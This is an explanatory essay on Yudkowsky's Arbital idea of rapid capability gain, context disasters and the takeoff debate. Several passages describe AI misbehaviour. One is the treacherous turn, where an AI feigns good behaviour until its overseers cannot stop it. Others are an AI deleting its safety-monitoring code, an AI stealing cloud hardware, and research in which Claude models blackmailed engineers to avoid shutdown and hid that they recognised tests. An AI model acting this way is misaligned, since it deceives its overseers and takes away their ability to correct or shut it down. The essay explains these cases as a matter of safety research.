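# Rapid capability gain in Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital writing

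## What Arbital says rapid capability gain is

Rapid capability gain is a term from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want from them. It means growth in an AI's abilities that is fast compared with people's ability to notice, understand and respond to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the field's earliest writers, described the idea on a wiki named Arbital, among the traits that make an AI "advanced" enough to need alignment work. The worry is that people may test an AI and find it safe at one level of ability, but a fast enough gain may leave them no time to test it again at the next. The term also appears in a long argument over how quickly takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far above human level, would happen.

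Arbital began as an attempt to build a successor to Wikipedia. Alexei Andreev, one of its developers, recalls in *Arbital postmortem* (2018) that Yudkowsky brought him the idea around the summer of 2014 and that he at first said no. The developers hoped that volunteers would explain mathematics and, later, hold structured debates, but the site never found enough writers. According to the status report *What's up with Arbital?*, neither plan worked, though Yudkowsky kept using the site for his own pages on alignment. The project ended in 2017. By then Yudkowsky, his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, Paul Christiano (who later argued the other side of the takeoff dispute) and others had written a large body of alignment material, which LessWrong's *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* dates to about 2015 to 2017. Yudkowsky's share was roughly a quarter of a million words. The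 old site later deteriorated until it barely loaded. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* explains that in February 2025 the team behind LessWrong, a discussion forum, worked with MIRI to move the public pages there.

Neither Arbital's *AI alignment*, the index of the wiki's alignment pages, nor Arbital's *List* of alignment subjects has an entry for rapid capability gain. Yudkowsky wrote two paragraphs under that name within a longer page, Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, plus an entry with a few short notes in that page's summary list. The copy on LessWrong has small edits elsewhere but keeps both paragraphs word for word. With so little text, any interpretation depends heavily on how one reads a few sentences.

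### What makes an agent "advanced"

The longer page discusses when different alignment problems arise, depending on which abilities an AI has gained. Yudkowsky counts an AI as sufficiently advanced when the safety methods meant for advanced agents become relevant to it and it could decisively affect the large-scale course of events. He gives no necessary and sufficient definition, because an AI could become powerful in several ways. He also dismisses disputes over the word "intelligent", saying that if a program is building a Dyson sphere (a shell of solar collectors around a star), he doesn't care whether a philosophy student agrees to call it that.

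His worked example is the off switch, which *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) also uses. An AI has a reason to resist shutdown only once it knows that it runs on a computer, that the computer has a switch, and that being off would keep it from its goals. It must also be able to work backwards from a result it wants to the actions that would achieve it, across many domains at once. Yudkowsky calls the first ability "big-picture strategic awareness" and the second "cross-domain consequentialism". Each is an advanced agent property, meaning an ability or trait at which an AI begins to raise alignment problems. When he wrote, he thought machine learning systems were nowhere near this point.

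In an introductory remark that bears directly on fast gains, Yudkowsky says people may need to have solved a problem by the time an AI first crosses the relevant threshold, so he does not intend the thresholds as alarms for when society should start thinking about it.

A commenter on the page complained that Yudkowsky moved between two views, one that researchers should worry about extremely powerful agents and another that most of the trouble comes at intermediate levels, where an AI is better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The complaint seems fair for the page as a whole. Rapid gain is one topic that connects the two views, since it concerns how long an AI would spend at the intermediate levels.

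Yudkowsky sorts the properties into two lists. Absolute-threshold properties depend on an AI's level of ability, regardless of how capable humans are. Strategic awareness is one, because whether an AI knows that it can be switched off doesn't depend on human skill. Relative-threshold properties depend on how the AI compares with humans. For instance, an AI is "cognitively uncontainable" when it can find options in some domain that humans did not think of, so the threshold would be higher if humans were more imaginative. The edit history on LessWrong shows that Yudkowsky first called this class "Human-relative".

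### Large gains and rapid gains

Growth in capability appears in both lists, and a reader can easily run the two entries together.

The absolute list includes substantial gains relative to the domains in which people have already trained and verified the AI. Yudkowsky treats such a gain as the qualifying condition for many context disasters, in which an AI that behaved well while weak produces bad outcomes once it is more capable or less constrained. General intelligence could bring such a gain, because an AI that can learn new subjects may pick up skills that nobody set out to give it. Self-improvement could too, but Yudkowsky keeps it separate because nobody knows whether it requires general intelligence. The gain can happen at any speed. For example, an AI whose makers checked it on bookkeeping would qualify if it acquired a shrewd grasp of human psychology over ten years.

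Arbital puts rapid capability gain in the relative list. It describes the gains as rapid "relative to human abilities to react to them", or relative to people's ability to learn about them and develop responses. A chess program that went from club player to world champion overnight would have improved faster than anyone could prepare for, without leaving the domain its makers tested. The dangerous case is an AI that moves into untested domains faster than people can follow. Yudkowsky worries that more than one context disaster might then happen at a time.

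A rough list near the foot of the page, which Yudkowsky marked as work in progress, also keeps the ideas separate. One item is improvement beyond the well-tested phase, from any source. Another is speed that surpasses human reaction times in some interesting domain, with four words beneath it, "socially, organizationally, individually, materially". Reaction times can differ across these levels. One engineer may spot a change in an afternoon, while her company needs weeks to agree on a response and a supplier needs months to deliver new equipment, so the same gain can be slow for her but rapid for the others.

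Yudkowsky gives no numbers, but a simple calculation illustrates the definition. Suppose an AI's ability on some measure doubles every D months, and people need R months to notice a change, work out what it means and put a safeguard in place. By then, the ability has grown by a factor of 2^(R/D). If doubling takes a year and the response takes three months, the factor is about 1.2, and a safeguard designed for the old system probably still works, but if doubling takes three months and the response takes a year, the factor is 16.

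The factor of 16 need not surprise anybody, because it comes from an unbroken curve that a forecaster could have drawn years in advance. So the definition does not require a discontinuity, meaning a jump well above the earlier trend on some stated measure. A discontinuity doesn't guarantee a rapid gain in Yudkowsky's sense either. If a translation program made ten years' worth of progress in one release, and its users then spent a year checking it before they relied on it, people would have kept up. The same growth curve can therefore be rapid for one society and manageable for another. Better monitoring, or institutions that decide faster, would move the threshold without any change in the AI.

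The definition also doesn't require an intelligence explosion, a run of self-improvement in which each gain triggers a larger one. The summary list has a separate entry for that. Yudkowsky separates the two ideas again on another Arbital page, *general intelligence* (now on LessWrong). There he describes an AI that is far more capable than humans only because it runs orders of magnitude faster and spreads across several computing clusters, which share information with much higher bandwidth than human speech. Such an AI would not need a deeper algorithm than the human brain's or a history of rewriting itself. He also observes that people who give more weight to general intelligence tend to worry more about fast gains, because they expect an AI that is good at one thing to become good at others soon after.

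### Where a rapid gain could come from

The two paragraphs on rapid capability gain deal with its causes. Together with the notes in the summary list they give five routes.

**More hardware** can make an AI rapidly more capable only if its algorithms scale well and it runs on far less computing power than people could obtain for it. A program that already plays perfect tic-tac-toe, for example, gains nothing from a bigger computer. *The Problem*, an essay on AI risk, points out that giving an AI ten times the computing power is sometimes just a matter of connecting ten times as many GPUs, the chips that run most AI. A recent version needs no retraining. A newsletter post from Forethought, a research organisation, uses "compute extrapolation" to mean methods that let a model perform better on a task by using more computing power, even in amounts that never occurred in training. Its author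 thinks this makes testing for dangerous capabilities much harder. A laboratory that tests a model with a modest amount of computing power learns little about what the model will do for a customer who uses a thousand times as much.

**Hardware the AI obtains for itself.** Yudkowsky's alternative condition is that the AI understands internet security well enough to acquire much more computing power. For example, it could break into a cloud provider and run copies of itself on the provider's servers. The scaling condition still applies, since stolen computers help only an AI that can use them. This is the only route that requires the AI to plan. It has to know that it runs on hardware, that other hardware exists, and that people will try to stop it if they find out, so it would already have several of the other advanced agent properties.

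**Better algorithms from the programmers.** The AI may play no part in this kind of gain. Its developers keep finding more efficient methods, so that, for example, the system they release in June does with one machine what January's system needed ten to do. Software can improve by large factors. LessWrong's *computing overhang* cites a 2010 report by a council of scientific advisers to the US president on how much faster a standard production-planning program had become. Yudkowsky requires only that the developers move along "a relatively rapid curve", which need not get steeper.

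**Hardware overhang** is computing power, already in use or available, that a better algorithm could suddenly exploit far more efficiently. According to the summary list, it might arise if developers run an early, clumsy AI on vast amounts of hardware, because that is the only way to make it work, and somebody later finds out how to use the hardware properly. Suppose a company needs 100,000 chips to run one such system, and a new method then cuts the requirement to 1,000. The company can run a hundred copies the same week without buying anything. This route combines the previous ones, but it deserves separate mention because the slow part, building and powering the data centre, is already done.

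Other writers use the phrase somewhat differently. *Hardware overhang* (2018), by the AI forecasting project AI Impacts, describes hardware that already exists in the world at large. Its owners can divert it to AI as soon as somebody writes the software, so the first powerful system is soon one of many. *Taboo “compute overhang”* includes a proposal to distinguish an overhang that exists before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can learn new domains as humans can) from one that remains afterwards. Yudkowsky's wording fits the second kind best, since the inefficient AI is already running when the improvement comes.

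An AGI could gain capabilities rapidly if its limits fail or somebody removes them. Developers might restrict an AGI's powers because a limited task doesn't need unlimited abilities. One design in Arbital's index is the "behaviorist genie", an AI that its makers forbid to model minds in much detail, so that it can do engineering without learning to manipulate its operators. Yudkowsky warns that limited AGIs may have capability overhangs, abilities they could easily acquire and that appear once the restriction is gone. His discussion of general intelligence describes an AI that can drive blue cars and so can very nearly drive red ones. Its designers would have to add features specifically to prevent that, and if those features break, the AI can drive red cars immediately. It is uncertain how far this carries over to engineering and psychology. Yudkowsky lists, among the positions people have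 seriously held, the view that an AI could be a superhumanly good engineer and still not be very good at modelling human minds.

### The advice

In the second of his two paragraphs, Yudkowsky condenses most of this into two signs that a developer can check in an existing system. The first is that people are currently improving the AI swiftly. The second is that it has improved significantly as they added hardware and could still receive orders of magnitude more. If either is true, he writes, we can "potentially expect" rapid gains in the future. He attaches no probability or date to this. The test is also loose, because many young technologies improve swiftly for a while and then stop, and neither sign shows how long the improvement will last.

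Yudkowsky's advice is modest enough to hold despite that looseness. He recommends that developers start "future-proofing the safety properties early on", which they can do whether or not they control the pace of the gain. This means going through the reasons for thinking a system safe and asking which of them depend on its present weakness. For example, "It cannot find a way out of this test environment" may stop being true once the system runs on more chips. Such a reason needs to be replaced while the system is still weak, because after a rapid gain, by definition, people are already behind. Another possible response is to slow the gain down, and Yudkowsky has a separate Arbital page on keeping a first AGI from improving itself as fast as it can.

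## Why safety tests on a weaker AI may fail after a fast gain

One common plan for making an advanced AI safe is to watch how it behaves while it is still weak. If it behaves well, its developers let it grow, and if it behaves badly, they fix it or start again. Arbital's *Context disaster* begins with an example about two barrels to explain why this plan could fail even if the developers test carefully.

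Using safety tests on a weak AI to predict how it will behave after a large gain in ability is like sampling one barrel to predict the contents of another. Suppose someone draws 300 balls at random from a very large barrel, and all of them are white. She can then be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in a hundred balls in that barrel are another colour, but her draws don't justify the same confidence about a second barrel.

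The tests can still be useful, because two barrels can have similar contents. Strictly speaking, measurements of the electron's mass made before 1 January 2017 came from a different barrel than later ones, but nobody expects the mass to have changed on that date. So anyone who distrusts early tests needs a specific reason to think that the stronger AI will differ in some way that matters. Yudkowsky asks how shocked we should be, on a scale from 1 to 10, if an AI that behaved well in development later produced bad outcomes. People who expect alignment to be difficult would answer about 1, and they have three kinds of failure in mind.

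### Three kinds of context disaster

A goal may give good results only because the AI has few options. In Arbital's deliberately simple fable, programmers train an AI to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can make people smile only by doing its work well. Later it controls some robots and finds that it can tickle people. The programmers forbid tickling, but the AI then becomes clever enough to realise that heroin would make people "happy" as its goal defines the word. Apart from the ban on tickling, the AI's goal stays the same as its options grow.

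A little notation makes this more precise. Let U be the score that the AI's own goal gives to an action, and V the value of the result to people, with zero meaning that nobody ever switched the AI on. The AI always picks the available action with the highest U. Call its choice from a narrow set of actions *n*, and its choice from a later, wider set *w*. The failure occurs when

V(*n*) > 0 but V(*w*) < 0.

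Three invented actions are enough to show it:

| Action | When the AI can take it | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | From the start | 5 | 5 |
| B | From the start | 3 | 3 |
| C | Only after a gain in ability | 100 | −100 |

At first the AI picks A, and people are 5 better off. U and V agree exactly on A and B, so no test limited to those two actions could reveal that the AI's goal differs from what people want. Once C becomes available, the AI picks it, and V falls to −100. Arbital's full version uses expected values, since neither the programmers nor the AI knows for certain what an action will do. During testing, both expect good results, and both are right about the actions the AI can take at that point.

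Goodhart's Curse is part of Arbital's explanation for why the action with the highest U would be bad for people. If U is an imperfect copy of V, picking the highest U also tends to pick the places where U overstates V. This overstatement tends to grow with the number of options. Suppose each option's U is its V plus an independent error, and both V and the error follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With two options, the highest U overstates that option's V by about 0.4 on average, and with a thousand, by about 2.3. In this example, though, the chosen option's V rises by the same amount, so people are better off with the longer list.

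A disaster therefore requires the extreme values of U to lie where V is terrible, and ordinary error doesn't guarantee that. One reason to expect it, according to Arbital, is that a very high score often comes from pushing one quantity to its limit. For example, the most efficient way to make smiles might be to turn all available matter into microscopic smiley faces, which would leave no room for people. How often real goals behave like this is an empirical question that the notation can't settle.

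Patches may not help much, because they usually block one expression of a tendency and leave the tendency in place. Safety mechanisms can fail in the same way. Arbital describes a block of code that detects a certain kind of bad thought, suspends the AI and alerts the programmers. The code works throughout development, but then a more advanced version of the AI notices that the code can only hinder its present goal, and deletes the code.

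The second kind of failure is the treacherous turn, a term from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The AI behaves well on purpose at first. In the fable, it remembers that its programmers changed its goal after the tickling. It can predict that they would change it again if it gave anybody heroin, so it does nothing alarming until they can no longer stop it.

In the same example, suppose a smaller bad action, D, with a U of 10 and a V of −10, becomes available before C. If the AI takes D, people notice the damage and rewrite its goal, so it gets a U of 10 and never reaches C. If it takes A now and C later, it gets a total U of 105, so an AI that cares about the total will choose A. The programmers see a V of 5 and expect more of the same, but the AI already expects C to bring a V of −100, unlike in the earlier case, where it didn't know where its goal would lead. Arbital adds that the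 AI may correctly expect good results for people until the turn. The programmers' observations would then be accurate but cover too short a period.

Arbital uses "revving into the red" for the remaining failures, in which heavier optimization makes some part of the system behave in a way it never did before, without deception or any new action. One example is an AI that gives simpler theories of the universe a higher probability. During development it considers only ordinary theories, but with more computing power it starts to consider strange ones in which its choices affect enormous numbers of people. A one-in-a-billion chance of helping 10^15 people counts as a million people helped on average, so it outweighs the certainty of helping a thousand, and remote possibilities come to dominate the AI's decisions. Greater intelligence would not automatically correct this, because how much weight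 to give tiny chances of huge effects isn't a purely factual question. In another example, parts of the AI become so heavily optimized that they begin to make plans of their own and try to take control of the whole system.

This last category is the weakest as a prediction. It includes whatever doesn't fit the other two, and several of its examples depend on an AI having an explicit formula for probabilities or values, which today's language models don't have.

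### What speed adds

All of these failures could also happen under slow growth. An AI might take twenty years to reach action C, and C would be just as bad. But a fast gain makes the failures harder to catch. The simplest reason is that nobody may have tested the stronger system.

A fast gain can also remove the warning signs. Under slow growth, an AI that isn't hiding anything would have option D for a while before it had option C. It would take D and do limited harm, and people would learn that U and V differ. If C and D become available in the same week, the AI goes straight to C, because C scores 100 and D scores only 10.

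Safety problems may also appear faster than people can fix them. As an invented example, suppose that a new problem appears each time an AI's capability doubles, and that each takes four months to fix. If doubling takes a year, people have eight months between fixing one problem and facing the next. If doubling takes a month, three more problems appear before the first is fixed, and a team that handles them one at a time would have about ten unfixed after a year.

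Real problems won't arrive on such a regular schedule, and several teams can work at once. The four months may also shrink, because AI can do some of the repair work. *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude, Anthropic's own model, trained other models to correct ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and violations of privacy. Claude found fixes for all ten that improved scores on public benchmarks without reducing the models' abilities. If repairs speed up as fast as capabilities do, the backlog need not grow. However, these were known failures with existing tests. A context disaster would be a failure nobody has seen yet, and people would have to find it before any AI could start working on a benchmark for it.

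Researchers may also have little time to find it early. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay for a general audience, compares research on weak AI to medical research that can use only mice. The essay treats this limit as temporary, since researchers will eventually have more human-like AIs to study. The worry is that by then companies may already be copying those AIs in large numbers and using them to build better ones, so the period in which the research is both possible and useful could be short.

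### Danaher's objection and the con man

The philosopher John Danaher described a "safety test objection" to predictions of AI catastrophe. According to this objection, developers can test an AI in a constrained environment before they release it, and rigorous testing should let them ensure that it poses no existential risk.

Before discussing context disasters, Arbital describes some practical weaknesses of safety testing. The project that moves fastest may not be a careful one. The people watching the AI connect it to the outside world, so its environment may be less constrained than it looks. Developers may also find that nothing they know how to build passes the test they originally wanted. Arbital compares this to writing a sorting program by generating random code and keeping whatever sorts correctly. No program passes, and eventually someone gets frustrated and lowers the standard.

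Danaher was more troubled by the treacherous turn. If an AI can behave well in order to deceive its testers, then it seems that no amount of empirical evidence could rule the danger out, which he thought had "some pretty profound epistemic costs". He later compared the idea to sceptical theism, a defence of religion which holds that the evil in the world might secretly serve a good God's purposes, just as an AI's good behaviour might hide bad intentions.

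Yudkowsky accepts part of this. Suppose a man is due to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let a con man steal ten billion from you instead. On Tuesday you ask him for some five-dollar bills, and he hands them over. A con man would do that as readily as an honest man, so you have learned almost nothing about whether he is honest.

The reasoning uses Bayes' rule to work out how far evidence should change a belief. The rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. If you began with a one in ten chance that the man was a con man, the prior odds were 1 to 9. He would hand over the bill whether or not he was a con man, so the ratio is about 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 9, even after a hundred bills.

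An unsafe AI is about as likely as a safe one to behave well in tests only if it already has a plan and the skill to hide it. A less skilled AI might slip, and one that can't model its testers can't set out to fool them. Good behaviour is therefore quite informative about a weak AI, but becomes less so as the AI gets better at predicting what people want to see. Bad behaviour remains informative however capable the AI becomes.

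*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* illustrates the same difficulty with the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times and looked clean while rivals failed drug tests. Suppose developers change how they train an AI and then catch it deceiving people less often. The AI may have become more honest, better at deception, or better at judging when somebody would catch it. The essay notes that this last result could still be useful if people audited AIs often enough.

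Yudkowsky answers the charge of total scepticism by saying that his argument covers only one kind of evidence, the short-term results of an AI's outward behaviour. People could still monitor the AI's thinking and keep a log that it can't erase, to catch its first intention to hide its thoughts before it can act on it. He imagines an entrepreneur who has worn a thought recorder since birth, which would have recorded the first time he thought about fooling thought recorders. Suspicion is also reasonable where the motive for pretending is plain. It is easy to see why a con man would cultivate a warm handshake, but much harder to see why a benevolent God would create malaria.

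The reply seems sound, but the log would help mainly against a treacherous turn. An AI that hasn't yet discovered action C has no thoughts about C to record. The log also has to record the AI's thoughts after it first wants to conceal something and before it can, and a fast gain might shorten that period from years to days.

Current language models often write out their reasoning before they act, which gives developers something like a thought recorder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute which suggest that this reasoning is becoming less reliable for oversight.

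Researchers can also look inside the model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's internal activity in words, and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is good, the words must carry much of the original information. Using this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the team found cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so, which a test of outward behaviour would have missed. They confirmed the findings with independent methods. Recognising a test is a long way from plotting against the testers, but an AI would need that ability to behave well only when watched.

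### How far good behaviour carries over in current models

Experiments can partly answer whether good behaviour transfers from one set of situations to another. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), after earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. The tests tempted a model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

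The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that resembled the tests and in which the AI always resisted the temptation. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 per cent to 15 per cent. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1 per cent.

The team then used conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. These conversations were quite unlike the tests, where the AI itself faces the dilemma and can act on it. Even so, they worked as well as the large set of test-like examples with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit. In other experiments, the team trained models on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs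 that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 per cent to 19 per cent, although few of the stories involved anything related to blackmail.

So good behaviour can carry over to very different situations, which counts against any reading of the barrels on which early training gives no evidence about later conduct. But whether it carries over depends on the training method. Training on test-like cases improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits that the team had held back. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect while doing little to reduce it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained in this way, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

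Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found a result that closely resembles the agreement of U and V on actions A and B. They gave models documents about the values an AI should have, then trained them to behave well. Two models with identical training in good behaviour could still adopt different values, depending on which documents they were given, so the examples of good behaviour did not determine what the models would do in other situations.

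Jack Lindsey of Anthropic is more pessimistic than Kutasov's results might suggest. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov's team was looking for the methods that transfer best and also found some that transfer badly.

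Both accounts mostly concern transfer between situations at roughly the same level of ability, while the argument about rapid gain concerns an AI that becomes much more capable after testing. Anthropic has applied the better methods to every model it has released since Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, which is mildly encouraging. But it trained and tested each of those models again, and a fast enough gain would leave no time for that. Kutasov and colleagues write that they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale, though they have not seen them weaken so far.

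In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, who posts as evhub (2025), considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. *Returning to ARC*, a post on the direction of alignment research, gives a guess of a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods for alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. It also points out that many of these methods could fail together. If very capable models learn to game their training however developers set it up, no approach that relies on choosing better training data will work.

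## Yudkowsky's case for fast gain and the case for gradual progress

Developers' time to repair failing safety methods would depend largely on how quickly AI improves once it can do AI research. Yudkowsky has long argued that AI could then become far more capable in a year or less. His main opponents have been the economist Robin Hanson and, later, Christiano, who expect progress to build up through many weaker systems.

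### How gains could feed on themselves

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that a very intelligent machine would be better than people at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a still better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats this as an open question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further an AI improves when it applies its present intelligence to improving itself.

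Suppose every gain in ability leads to a further gain *k* times as large. If *k* is 0.5, a first gain of 1 leads to gains of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, and the total approaches 2 however long the process runs. If *k* is 1.2, the gains get bigger each time, and the first gain plus ten further rounds comes to

1 + 1.2 + 1.2² + … + 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 32.

Ten more rounds bring the total to about 225. Nothing in the formula limits the total, so it keeps growing until an outside resource, such as hardware, runs out.

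The value of *k* alone doesn't determine the speed. Ten rounds could take ten years or ten days, depending on how long each lasts. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. There *k*, the average number of neutrons that each neutron went on to produce, was 1.0006. The reaction doubled every two minutes because its growth depended on the 0.6 per cent of neutrons that came out late. With the same *k* and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi understood this well enough to shut the reactor down safely after 28 minutes. Yudkowsky thinks nobody understands AI that well, though he doesn't offer the reactor as evidence of how AI will behave.

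He describes three possible outcomes. If *k* is below 1, self-improvement fizzles out, perhaps because each further step needs exponentially more computing power. If *k* is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up a world economy that already grows by reinvesting its output, which is roughly the view he attributes to Hanson. If *k* is well above 1 and the rounds are short, an intelligence explosion follows.

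Yudkowsky argues for the explosion by contrasting AI with people. Farming, science and computers made people richer and better informed, but nobody could use those gains to enlarge a brain or speed up its neurons. An AI could use its gains to make itself larger, faster or better designed. The early rounds of improvement could also be short, because rewriting software and renting (or stealing) servers don't require a new chip factory.

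In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander recounts another of Yudkowsky's arguments. Minds that ran a million times as fast as ours would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and as many years of thinking as separate Socrates' birth from Turing's death in about 21 hours. It would be strange if they still needed eighteen months to design the next generation of chips. Alexander adds that at such speeds something other than thinking would limit the speed of progress. The argument is a good reason not to assume that old growth rates will continue, but it doesn't establish a new rate.

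### Chimpanzees and AlphaZero

Yudkowsky's evidence for high returns comes largely from human evolution. He summarised it in an interview with the writer Sam Harris, quoted in a comment on the LessWrong post *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*. He argues that as human ancestors' brains grew, each increase improved survival and reproduction more than the one before, which shouldn't have happened if intelligence became exponentially harder to gain. He also observes that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take evolution ten times as long as the step before it, though he calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".

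According to Alexander, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase made little difference to the world, while the second led to language, mathematics and nuclear weapons. Natural selection had favoured people who could chip hand axes and outwit their rivals, but the same kind of brain could also build a nuclear plant. Yudkowsky concludes that a fairly small change in design can bring ability in many domains at once, and that AI developers might come across such a change too.

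His example from AI is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games such as Go and chess. In less than a day it surpassed what Go players had worked out over centuries, without studying human games or having code written specially for Go. Yudkowsky told Harris that AGI might improve as quickly, and that even a year would be very little time to prepare. But he said the scenario he feared would not happen if the process took twenty years.

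AlphaZero is good evidence that human skill is not a natural limit and that one program can surpass a civilisation's accumulated expertise. It is weaker evidence about how quickly AI would improve in other fields. A Go program can play itself millions of times, and the rules immediately determine who won, whereas an AI that designs a drug has to wait for somebody to test it. AI research lies somewhere in between, because small experiments can finish in minutes but training a large model takes weeks or months.

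### Why gradualists expect weaker systems first

Christiano made his case for gradual progress in a 2018 essay. Yudkowsky quotes and disputes large parts of it in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a record of their online exchange. Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a machine is usually easier to build, so somebody usually builds it first. If an extremely powerful AI would transform the world, then a slightly worse one should transform it almost as much, and sooner. Investors have a reason to fund the earlier version. If a company could raise some sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have raised half as much for an AI that merely changed the economy, and earned profits in the meantime. Christiano applies the same reasoning to self-improvement, and expects AI that is mediocre at it before AI that is great at it.

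This makes Christiano a gradualist: he expects slightly weaker systems to have large effects before powerful AI arrives. His test for this is whether world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, growing nearly 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19 per cent a year, so people would live through several years of extraordinary growth before the most extreme period began. They could use those years to study AIs just below human level and to involve governments. Alexander reports, however, that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

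*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question in 2008. Hanson's argument is about where improvements come from. He imagines a company, UberTool, that plans to keep using its tools to improve its tools in secret until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knows is Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted tools that would help his team build better tools, and he correctly foresaw much of the future of computing. But he lost most of his funding a few years later, and the team dispersed.

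Hanson argues that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Competitors also learn from one another, and the more information leaks between them, the smaller the leader's advantage. It would therefore be hard for a single AI project to outrun everyone else.

Yudkowsky replied that what matters is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. The computer mouse made Engelbart's engineers more productive but didn't improve their brains. That seems a fair reason to doubt that Engelbart is a close precedent. It doesn't answer the point about leaks, though, because a rival that copied a self-improving AI would have the same advantage. Hanson's alternative is also fast. Yudkowsky cites Hanson's 1998 prediction that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year.

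### Whether evolution is a good guide to machine learning

The chimpanzee comparison is awkward for gradualists because it seems to show a slightly worse version of humans that had almost none of their impact. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy improvements in those abilities could go unused for a long time. AI companies, by contrast, want useful systems and would adopt such improvements as soon as they found them. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes ever better products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions, but only because the managers had overlooked something obvious.

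Yudkowsky replies that evolution wasn't selecting humans for nuclear engineering either, yet their general ability still appeared after a fairly small number of genetic changes. He takes this as a fact about what kinds of minds are possible, regardless of what the designer was aiming at. If no half-working version of that ability is possible, no amount of investment can produce one. He allows that gradient descent, which trains current AI through a long series of small corrections, may follow a smoother path than evolution did.

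*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* raises a different objection. Most of what an animal learns dies with it, and natural selection then makes one small change to the genes. Culture let people pass some of that learning on. The essay estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns survives. Developers don't train AI by discarding everything each model learned and keeping only a small change to its design, so a future AI has no comparable waste to suddenly eliminate.

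Together these objections make evolution a poor guide to how fast AI will improve. They are weaker against Yudkowsky's narrower claim that a modest change in a brain can make it much more general. Alexander concluded that nobody should give the analogy much weight. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's reply about chimpanzees. But its author moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, and notes that Christiano's scenario is already much faster than any mainstream view.

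### Speed without a jump

Both sides often argue about whether progress will be smooth, but Yudkowsky's conclusion doesn't depend on that. The commenter under *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* who quotes the Harris interview also lists his key claims. One is that an AI of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal. Another is that AIs with very different goals would pursue many of the same means, such as acquiring resources. The third is "rapid capability gain and large capability differences". From there the list turns to safety:

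- Superhuman intelligence breaks things that hold at lower levels.
- Developers have to get important parts of the design right the first time.
- If something goes wrong, a powerful mind may be searching for holes in the safety measures.
- These problems don't appear in the same form while people are simply trying to make today's systems work.

The commenter says that Yudkowsky expects sudden jumps. But as far as the commenter knows, Yudkowsky's position depends on how capable AGI becomes and how fast it gets there in absolute terms. On this account, he could stop expecting sudden jumps or self-improvement and still hold his position.

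Alexander gives an example of a smooth process that would feel sudden. Suppose an AI's effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, and that researchers can measure it only vaguely. After five years its IQ is only about 24, and the AI has produced little beyond a few papers in minor journals. In the seventh year its IQ goes from 73 to 219 and everything in society changes. Somebody who later found the right measure would see that the growth rate had been constant.

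Yudkowsky made much the same point in his 2021 reply to Christiano. He wrote that there was a nearly critical nuclear pile before the first critical one, but only an hour before. A small gain in ability could also cause a large change in an AI's behaviour. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing would have reason to wait, because people would catch it, while one that could hide everything might act. He also doubted that world output would give any warning. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years, so weaker AI may hardly affect the economy. Until the world suddenly ended, he expected output to grow by about 5 per cent a year.

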